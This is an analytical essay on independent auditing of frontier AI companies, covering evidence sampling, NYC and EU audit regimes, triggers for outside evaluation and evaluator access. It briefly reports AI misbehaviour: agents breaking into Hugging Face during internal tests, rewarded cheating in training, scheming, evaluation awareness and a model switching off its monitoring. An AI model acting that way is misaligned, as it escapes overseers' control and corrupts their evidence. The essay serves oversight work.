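Buck, of Redwood Research, who writes on LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A team generates a fact when it measures whether a model can write attack code, and analyses evidence when it judges from all the measurements whether a release is safe. Buck thinks companies should produce most of the facts that matter to a risk assessment, and outsiders need to produce only a fairly small share.

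One reason is that the two jobs probably require different skills. Someone good at breaking into a network isn't necessarily good at assessing a hundred-page argument about catastrophic risk, and Buck sees little benefit in having the same organisation employ both kinds of people. By this classification, capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute generate facts, while METR's review of the sabotage report analyses evidence. Buck finds it odd that writing on AI audits, such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treats the two as one activity.

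Financial auditing divides the work in a similar way. A company keeps its own books and prepares its accounts, and the auditor checks a selection of entries. Sampling works well if the records are complete. Suppose an AI company lists 60 evaluations and has misreported six of them. An auditor who repeats ten, chosen at random, has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. Repeating 20 raises the chance to 92%.

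Suppose the company ran 66 evaluations and left the six with the worst results off the list. The auditor could repeat the other 60 and find every score correct. Omitted evidence is therefore the main weakness in the argument that companies should supply the facts. A company can omit evidence without being dishonest, as happened with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the company's list with records that someone else made or that serve another purpose. For example, the auditor can use compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. If a company's data centres recorded 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and its known services, training runs and tests account for only 95 million, the auditor can ask what used the other 5 million. The gap may come from a hidden training run or poor bookkeeping. Brundage and colleagues also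 suggest taking random samples of logs, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting or paying employees who report missing evidence. In most audits at the lower levels, auditors will have to take claims about computing power on trust, because compute accounting is still technically difficult.

A company may also refuse to hand something over. Financial auditors can respond by giving a worse opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same when a company has no good reason for refusing. This removes the advantage of hiding bad news. The drawback, Buck points out, is that the rating then partly measures secrecy. The ratings project AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the project less credible as a result. An auditor can avoid this confusion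 by reporting poor security and a refusal to allow checks as separate findings.

Companies can therefore produce most of the facts, as long as the auditor can choose which ones to check and has an independent way to learn what is missing. The auditor should still run a few tests of its own. Government testers found jailbreaks that Anthropic's other channels had missed, and an auditor who only read the company's file would not have learned of them.

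### What outsiders cover and whether companies respond

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A vague statement that the developer had checked for bias earned 1, a benchmark result with little explanation earned 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret earned 3.

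Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates how much more outsiders do. The team included a developer's report because a model had come out, even if the report never mentioned bias. It found most outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects, and it kept only those that had passed peer review. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was. Still, the study shows that someone who reads only the developer's report will usually learn little about these subjects.

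Developers also report less than they used to in some areas. Meta described its bias tests in detail for the first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could report them. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers, one of whom said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

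Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reports. Only 15 of the 186 reports had any information on the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outside evaluators had published almost nothing on the subject because they needed facts from the companies. An outsider can ask a chatbot 10,000 questions to measure bias, but can't learn from the answers how much electricity its training used. For such subjects, an auditor's right to see records is more useful than further tests. The study left out joint work by developers and groups such as METR on dangers like biological weapons, so its scores don't apply to those tests.

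A company won't necessarily fix a problem that an evaluation finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, examines 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%).

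The study counted a response only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and said that it was responding to the finding. A quiet fix counted as no response, so companies probably ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. Developers have fixed some problems that government testers reported privately before release. But an outsider who has read a worrying evaluation usually can't learn whether the problem still exists. Governments also responded to few of the findings. The study documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case led to binding action.

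The Belfer Center study compares this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems and checking the corrections. An audit can include those procedures, whereas a company doesn't have to respond to a published test.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Skilled testers who had not built the models could examine them, and the exchange showed whether a test designed for one company's models worked on another's. But neither company could inspect the other's training records, release decisions or unpublished results, so the exchange covered the first row of the table and part of the second. The testers were also competitors, who might want to embarrass each other or go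 easy in the hope of similar treatment.

### New York's hiring audits

Trade associations warned that it would be too early to make audits compulsory while standards were immature. New York City's experience can test that warning. In July 2023, the city began requiring employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary.

The required measurement is simple. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex and racial group, then divides each share by the highest share. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

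For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Most of the others may still have been obeying the law, because it covers only tools that heavily influence a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

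The employer's discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply, because publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every published audit. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record of any change. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race.

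Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose in the example above another 25 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. If all 25 were women, the tool selected 42 of 125 women, and their impact ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.67. If all 25 were men, the tool selected women at a slightly higher rate than men. An audit that leaves out the 25 would report 0.84 in both cases. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing data, they found that the impact ratios of many tools could fall below 0.8.

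The law also left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur describe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. The city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency.

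The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had forced it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

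New York's experience gives only limited support to the argument about immature standards. The method for calculating bias was ready, but employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, the rules said too little about evidence, and the city checked audits poorly. A better test for bias would not have solved those problems. The comptroller's review also shows what a second, independent reader can add. Its staff found at least 17 potential problems in documents where the agency had found one.

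### Europe's platform audits

The criteria were much less settled in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met specific duties, such as confirming receipt of complaints, and a very broad duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to such things as public health and fundamental rights.

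Auditors gave most platforms at least one negative conclusion, but most of their opinions on individual duties were favourable. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article that draws on figures from KPMG, one of the auditing firms, reports that 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round received at least one negative conclusion, all except Wikipedia. In the second round, 21 of 23 services published reports, and 19 of those were negative. Negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Each year's positive, qualified and negative shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion.

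Auditors often gave no opinion on the most important duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that only X received a negative opinion on systemic risk. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their main systemic-risk duties because the European Commission was already investigating them, and the auditors said it might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

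*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion for Facebook. Where EY did give one, it generally copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definition of any vague term. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as at least seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user within a region for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. EY also declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, although the recommendation system is one of the main reasons people worry about such platforms.

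X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, took a different approach under the same law. It applied readability tests to X's terms of service and gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI reported that X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data but failed to produce the assessment. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

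The trade associations' argument is stronger here. Without settled criteria, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk, but did not judge whether that process had found the right risks. FTI worked under the same vague law and did more, so immature criteria explain only part of the weakness. The platforms chose and paid their auditors, and X could replace one that had criticised it. X may also have been further from compliance than the others, which would explain some of FTI's harsher findings.

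Tlaie and Farrell accept that the infrastructure for outside assessment of AI is incomplete, but warn that waiting would let poor practices become established. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the most serious uses, and cite the Digital Services Act as evidence that deep outside scrutiny is feasible. The first two rounds of audits under the Act weaken that example, since auditors with a legal right to relevant data often made little use of it. They also show that starting audits early can establish poor practices. BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many opinions during an investigation, and most platforms kept the same auditor for the second round.

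A weak audit can also do harm by reassuring people. When New York's law took effect, some news reports said companies would have to prove their hiring software was free from racial and gender bias, although the law only required them to publish certain ratios. A clean audit of an AI model's paperwork could mislead customers in the same way, perhaps more than a company's own report would, because it comes from an outsider.

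The European audits were still somewhat useful because they revealed how Facebook defines "frequently", and critics can now argue that seven violations a year is too lenient. An auditor of AI models who has no accepted measure of dangerous capability could similarly publish the developer's definition of "meaningful uplift" and check whether the developer applied it consistently. The report would need to state plainly that the auditor had not judged whether the definition was adequate.

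### Boeing, Enron and Wirecard

Other industries have suffered disasters both when companies checked themselves and when outsiders checked them. Boeing largely certified the 737 MAX itself, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than any outsider could, but a congressional investigation later found that the company had withheld crucial information from the American aviation regulator about a flight-control system involved in both crashes.

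Enron had an outside auditor and a mature set of accounting rules, so its collapse in 2001 can't be blamed on missing standards. The auditor stood to lose both consulting and audit fees if it objected. X's change of auditor raises a similar concern.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. EY had approved the company's accounts for years. The banks that supposedly held the money exposed the fraud by saying that Wirecard was not their client. An auditor could establish whether the cash existed by asking the banks, but not from documents supplied by the company or its associates. An AI auditor who wants to know whether a misuse filter was running should likewise get the logs directly from the servers, because a summary from the team that runs the filter may repeat that team's mistake.

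## When to bring in independent evaluators

A company that updates its models every few weeks can't have an outsider check every version, and the field has only a few hundred specialists, not enough to do the work. The company therefore needs triggers, conditions that bring in an independent evaluator whenever they occur. It should write them down before it has any test results. Otherwise the people who want to launch a model will also decide whether it needs an outside check.

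### Eight triggers

The most important factor in deciding when to bring in independent evaluators is the severity of the possible harm, because severity affects who suffers from a mistake. If a shopping assistant recommends the wrong kettle, the shop loses a sale. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, nearly all the victims have no connection to the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for careful checking. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides one possible cutoff, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

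Results near a threshold are another reason to bring in independent evaluators. A score can be defined as near if sampling error alone could have put it on the other side. In the earlier example of 40 intrusion tasks with a cutoff of 24, a model that solves 18 has a 95% interval of about 12 to 24, so scores from 18 to 23 count as near. In that range, the choice of prompt or the grading of one doubtful answer can decide the result, and testers usually know which result their managers want. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends repeating the tests in such cases. Outsiders who do so sometimes find errors in how the company ran the original tests.

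When a test is saturated or experts dispute its answers, the company has to rely on judgement, as Anthropic did with its survey of 16 employees. An outsider can't fix the test in time but can examine the argument the company makes in its place. The Frontier Model Forum lists common flaws for reviewers to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks.

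A company may also lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. Some knowledge about weapons is classified or very specialised, so developers may have to work with government agencies or pay experts more (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*). But a virologist who helps write a test is doing part of the internal team's job. That help adds expertise without making the evaluation independent, so someone else should judge the result.

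A major change to the model or its safeguards can make an earlier outside finding obsolete. As a practical rule, a change is major if it could alter the answer to a question that an outsider has already settled. AISI suggests testing again when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, and when the developer adds a feature such as web search or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It also suggests testing after outside developments, since somebody else's new software may bring out abilities that the original testers missed. Outsiders should also attack any new kind of safeguard, because nobody yet knows how it fails.

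Internal use before release needs its own rule for when to bring in independent evaluators, because employees may use a model for weeks before any customer does, sometimes with weaker safeguards and access to the company's own servers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so a rule that covered only releases would have applied too late.

After a serious incident, the people who know most about what happened may also be responsible for the controls that failed, so victims and regulators need an account from someone else. The company should set a lower bar for "serious" than the legal one. The New York State Legislature limits "critical safety incidents" mostly to events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model could break into another company's servers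 without meeting that definition.

The last reason to bring in independent evaluators is a public claim that others will rely on. A hospital that buys a model because its developer calls it safe has no access to the evidence behind that claim. Brundage and colleagues make verifying such claims central to their definition of frontier AI auditing. The case for an outside check gets stronger as more people depend on the claim, even if the model hasn't changed.

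### When internal evaluation is enough

Internal evaluation is enough when none of these triggers applies. This is true of most testing during development, such as choosing between two versions of a model or checking that a small update has not made it worse. It is also true of many products whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and reverse.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. For example, an outsider might repeat three of 20 tests without designing any new ones. The forum would also accept open-ended testing by employees who are sufficiently independent of the main testing team. This is a reasonable way to bring in fresh thinking, but it won't satisfy a customer who wants an outsider's conclusion.

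If the company decides that no trigger applies, it should record why, because it could abuse this discretion as easily as New York employers could abuse their freedom to decide whether the hiring law covered them. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of these decisions once a year.

### What the company can still change

The timing of an outside evaluation affects both what the evaluator can see and what the company can do about a problem.

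| Point of entry | What outsiders can examine | What the company can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | The threshold, tasks, scoring rule and plan for doubtful results | All of these, before anyone knows the score |
| During training | Training data, rewards and early versions of the model | The data and rewards, though starting again costs more as training goes on |
| Before internal use | An early working model and the controls planned for it | Which staff use it, what it can reach and what the company logs |
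| Before release | The finished model with its safeguards | Filters, customer access, the launch date and public claims |
| After release | Real use and the product that customers receive | Filters and access on the company's own servers, and the design of the next model |

Outside advice is easiest to act on at the design stage, and the Frontier Model Forum also considers reviews of test methods most useful while the design can still change. Correcting an unfair task before testing improves the test, but the same correction looks suspicious if it moves a known score to the safer side of a threshold. However, someone who has read only the design can't tell whether the team later ran the test properly.

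Evaluators who arrive just before release test almost exactly what customers will get, but deep problems are slow to fix by then. The company can add a filter in days, whereas retraining may take months. Ee and colleagues argue for moving safety work earlier for this reason. They point out that late training can make unsafe behaviour less frequent without removing it, in which case better training data might have worked better. Their argument concerns developers' own work, but it applies equally to outside evaluators whose findings might lead to retraining.

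After release, evaluators can study how people use the model. If they find a problem, the company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. For an open model, the evaluation before release is therefore the last one that can prevent misuse of that version.

### Selective use or access to training

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to use outside evaluators selectively, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Few organisations can evaluate models rigorously and securely, and their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Outside testing also takes time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets. For open-ended testing, the forum prefers to use a model that is about to be deployed or already in use, because an early version may have faults that the final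 product will not.

This is a sensible way to allocate scarce evaluators, but the forum's members are the developers who would have to give them access. If each developer decides case by case when outside testing is appropriate, the company with the most to hide can decide against it. Writing down in advance what triggers outside testing would keep it selective and remove much of that discretion.

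Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), wants outsiders to examine training as well as the finished model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, because evaluation awareness can undermine test results. If tests of the finished model can't settle whether it is scheming, evaluators also need to know how its behaviour developed. Evaluators who see only the final version can't observe that development and may have to rely on whatever records the developer kept.

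Apollo Research accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. But it argues that investigating scheming takes different skills from building a model, and that one outside group could develop those skills by working with several developers. A single cooperative company would not give the group enough experience, so such reviews would have to become normal practice. To protect trade secrets, the reviewer could read sensitive material and publish only a conclusion.

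Apollo also has an interest in this, because it does outside evaluation. Still, its argument for involving outsiders during training is strong for hidden goals and deception. OpenAI found that cheating had earned a high reward during training, and an outsider who reviewed training could have looked for that before the model was finished. The argument is weaker for testing whether a model knows enough to help grow a pathogen. The finished model is the right one to test for that, because an early version may know less. A company worried about both should bring in outsiders during training to look for hidden goals and deception, and before release to test for dangerous knowledge.

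### Requirements and promises to use outsiders

Some AI rules require developers to use outside evaluators, while others require them only to disclose whether they did. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires outside evaluators, but CSET describes the code as voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act, so a developer can decline to sign it but must still comply with the act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk.

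The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the evaluator rule in Appendix 3.5. Companies that sign must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have shown that the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Both exceptions are understandable, but they could excuse companies from many outside assessments. Repeating a full assessment for a slightly weaker copy of an assessed model would be wasteful, but relying on the earlier assessment would carry over any mistakes in it. Evaluators are also scarce, so a company may search in good faith and still not find one, even for a dangerous model. The company would then be excused from the outside check even though the model is no less dangerous.

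The obligation continues after release. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The code therefore applies both while a company can still delay a launch and once outsiders can study the real product.

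In the United States, the main promise to use outsiders is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should:

- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, both in training and in use;
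- have an internal team check that those controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The outside auditor's job under the accord is fairly narrow. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which the auditor checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A company could pass this check with a reckless threshold, as long as its controls enforced that threshold correctly. The White House described the job more broadly in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's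 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its statement that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Before work starts, a company and its auditor should agree which of these jobs the auditor will do.

In December the companies also agreed on deadlines. According to Stan, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

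### Duties to disclose

California and New York chose disclosure, and neither state's final law requires third-party audits. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's bill originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors, and California's AI policy working group had also recommended such audits.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

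New York has since moved closer to California's approach, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main duties in the New York State Legislature's text apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Like California, New York requires these developers to publish a framework that covers the use of third parties and to report, with each new model, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators could satisfy the reporting duty by disclosing that.

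New York's disclosure rules can give legal force to a voluntary promise to use outside evaluators. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the framework commits the company to an outside evaluation whenever a score is close to a threshold, skipping one could lead to a penalty. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The penalties may also discourage companies from making specific promises, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

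New York requires large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and developers are not required to have an outsider check the assessments behind them.

### A customer-service chatbot

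Suppose a furniture retailer downloads an open model, trains it further on 30,000 past customer chats and uses it to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. The model has no access to customer accounts. In a test on 2,000 chats held back from training, the model wrongly promises a refund in 12, or 0.6%. At 1,000 chats a day, that means about six false promises. If the retailer honours them at an average of $50 each, they cost about $300 a day.

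None of the triggers applies, so internal evaluation is enough. The harm is small and falls mostly on the retailer. Its staff can recognise a wrong answer about refunds, and nobody outside is relying on a safety claim. Anyone can download the original model, so the retailer's copy adds little to the risk of someone using the model to make a weapon. The extra training might have weakened the model's refusals, but the retailer can check this itself by giving both versions the same harmful requests.

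The retailer probably has no duties under the rules for the most advanced models either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's act. Training such a model further doesn't make the retailer a frontier developer unless the retailer itself uses an enormous amount of computing power. The safety chapter of the EU code is not aimed at companies like this. Ordinary consumer and privacy law still applies.

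The following year, the retailer lets the chatbot change delivery addresses and issue refunds. This is a major change, and the staff may not know how an attacker could trick the chatbot into opening someone else's account. The retailer should hire an outside security tester to investigate that question. It still has no reason to commission a study of biological weapons. If it later sells the chatbot to pharmacies and promises that it never gives advice on doses, an outsider should check that promise too, because the possible harm is more serious and other businesses will rely on it.

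### A score just below a biological threshold

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs a biological misuse filter if it solves at least 60 of 100 laboratory problems. Its new model solves 57, with a 95% interval from about 47 to 67. Biologists dispute the answer key for four of the problems the model failed, and it would score 61 if all four were marked correct. The company's two biologists have never worked with dangerous pathogens. The company wants to give the model to its staff next week and release it in six weeks, with a system card that describes it as below the threshold.

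Six triggers for outside evaluation apply: severe harm, a close result, a disputed test, missing expertise, internal use and a public claim. The company should first limit internal use to a small group, with logging and a filter. Outside biologists can then review the four disputed answers and a random sample of the other 96, without knowing how the model answered. If they reviewed only problems the model had failed, corrections could raise its score but never lower it. Specialists in pathogens should also write their own problems and test a version of the model without safeguards, because the company's staff may not have brought out its full ability.

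If there isn't time to settle whether the true score is above 60, the company can act as if the model had crossed the threshold and release it only with the filter. It still needs outsiders, but mainly to attack the filter. The European Commission's code calls for signatories to build in a safety margin for issues such as weak elicitation. With a margin of five problems, the company would have had to act at 55, and the four disputed answers would not have affected the decision.

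If the company has signed the EU code, it needs independent evaluators unless an exception applies. It could hardly call the model comparably safe to an older one that scored 40, and a search for evaluators that began six weeks before launch may not count as a reasonable effort. If it has signed the White House accord, its auditor should check that the filter works as intended, but the accord does not clearly require anyone to resolve the disputed answers. The company could release the model without outside evaluation under New York's act from January, as long as it disclosed this and had not promised an outside evaluation in its own framework.

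## Arranging access, independence and publication for outside evaluators

A developer and its outside evaluators have to agree on what question the evaluators will answer, what they may see, how long they have, who pays and who controls the published text. These terms can affect the findings as much as the evaluators' skill does. The two sides should settle them before there are any results, because afterwards each side will know which terms favor it.

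### The question and the access it requires

"Is this model safe?" is too broad a question for one investigation. Evaluators can learn more by asking a narrower one, such as whether a model has ever tried to switch off its own monitoring while working inside the company. But a narrow question can also keep evaluators from finding problems. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not examine the warnings in May because of the dates OpenAI chose. A contract can reduce this risk by letting evaluators add questions and publish a list of those they could not pursue.

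The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator with only the public interface can put the model in a simulated office and see whether it attacks the monitoring there. If the company also supplies the model's raw reasoning, the evaluator may learn that the model considered an attack or suspected it was being tested. With the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, the evaluator can suppress the model's awareness of being tested and rerun the experiment.

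To find out what the model did last month on the company's own servers, an outside evaluator needs logs and incident reports, and probably a conversation with the engineer who runs the logging, who may know that the logs omit one team's traffic. A week with the logs and that engineer could be more useful for this question than a month with the model's weights. The weights would be more useful for finding out what an attacker could do with the model.

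In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing materials are usually the hardest for a company to tailor to a review, since staff wrote them for another purpose. Written answers are easy to tailor, but they commit the company to statements that can be checked later. Staff may be franker in interviews, but what they say may be hard to publish.

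Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. As a precaution, evaluators can work on the company's equipment in its offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, but the company may then be able to see what they look up.

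### Time, computing power and money

An evaluator's computing budget can change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 40 hacking tasks on each independent attempt. With ten attempts per task, it will solve about 16 tasks, and with 50 it will solve about 37. If each attempt costs $25, the company can choose between those results by granting $10,000 or $50,000 of computing power. The contract should therefore base the budget on the number of attempts needed to answer the evaluator's question.

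Staff time varies just as much. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 104 person-weeks if all six are full-time. Assuming $400,000 a year per person for salary and overheads, staff time would cost a little over $200,000 for METR's assessment and about $800,000 for Apollo's. Neither figure includes computing power or the time the companies' employees spend answering questions.

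A company that pays its evaluator can stop paying after an unwelcome report. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and relies on other funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of AI models, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. The free access for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, or roughly 0.6% of those commitments. METR could probably replace a gift of that size, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model.

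Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator should also disclose consulting work for the company, recent or planned jobs there, and close personal relationships with its staff. Someone with a conflict of interest may still take part if few other people can do the work, and a colleague without the conflict can make the final judgement.

### Corrections, redactions and vetoes

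A company should have a fixed time to propose corrections to the evaluators' draft, because outsiders will sometimes misread an unfamiliar log. The evaluators should decide which corrections to accept, and if the two sides still disagree, the company can publish a reply. The evaluators should keep the original draft so that a later reviewer can see whether a correction changed a conclusion.

A veto lets the company stop the whole report. If an evaluator writes ten reviews and the company blocks the two most critical, the public will see eight favourable reviews and have no way to know about the others. Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review of its August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose this, and add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the publication process. That is reassuring about this review,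 but a published review can't show whether a company has blocked others. Authors who know a company can block their work may also write more gently from the start.

Redaction is usually easier to justify, since a report can contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. Its effect depends on which grounds are permitted, who decides, and whether the evaluator may say that the company removed something. Allowing the evaluator to say so does the company little harm and helps readers a great deal, because they can then tell when evidence for a conclusion is missing and they would have to take it on trust.

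### Three arrangements in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Because the pilot covered each company as a whole, METR can repeat it at intervals without waiting for a new model's release.

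The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

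In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access close to an employee's. The company can't veto the team's reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

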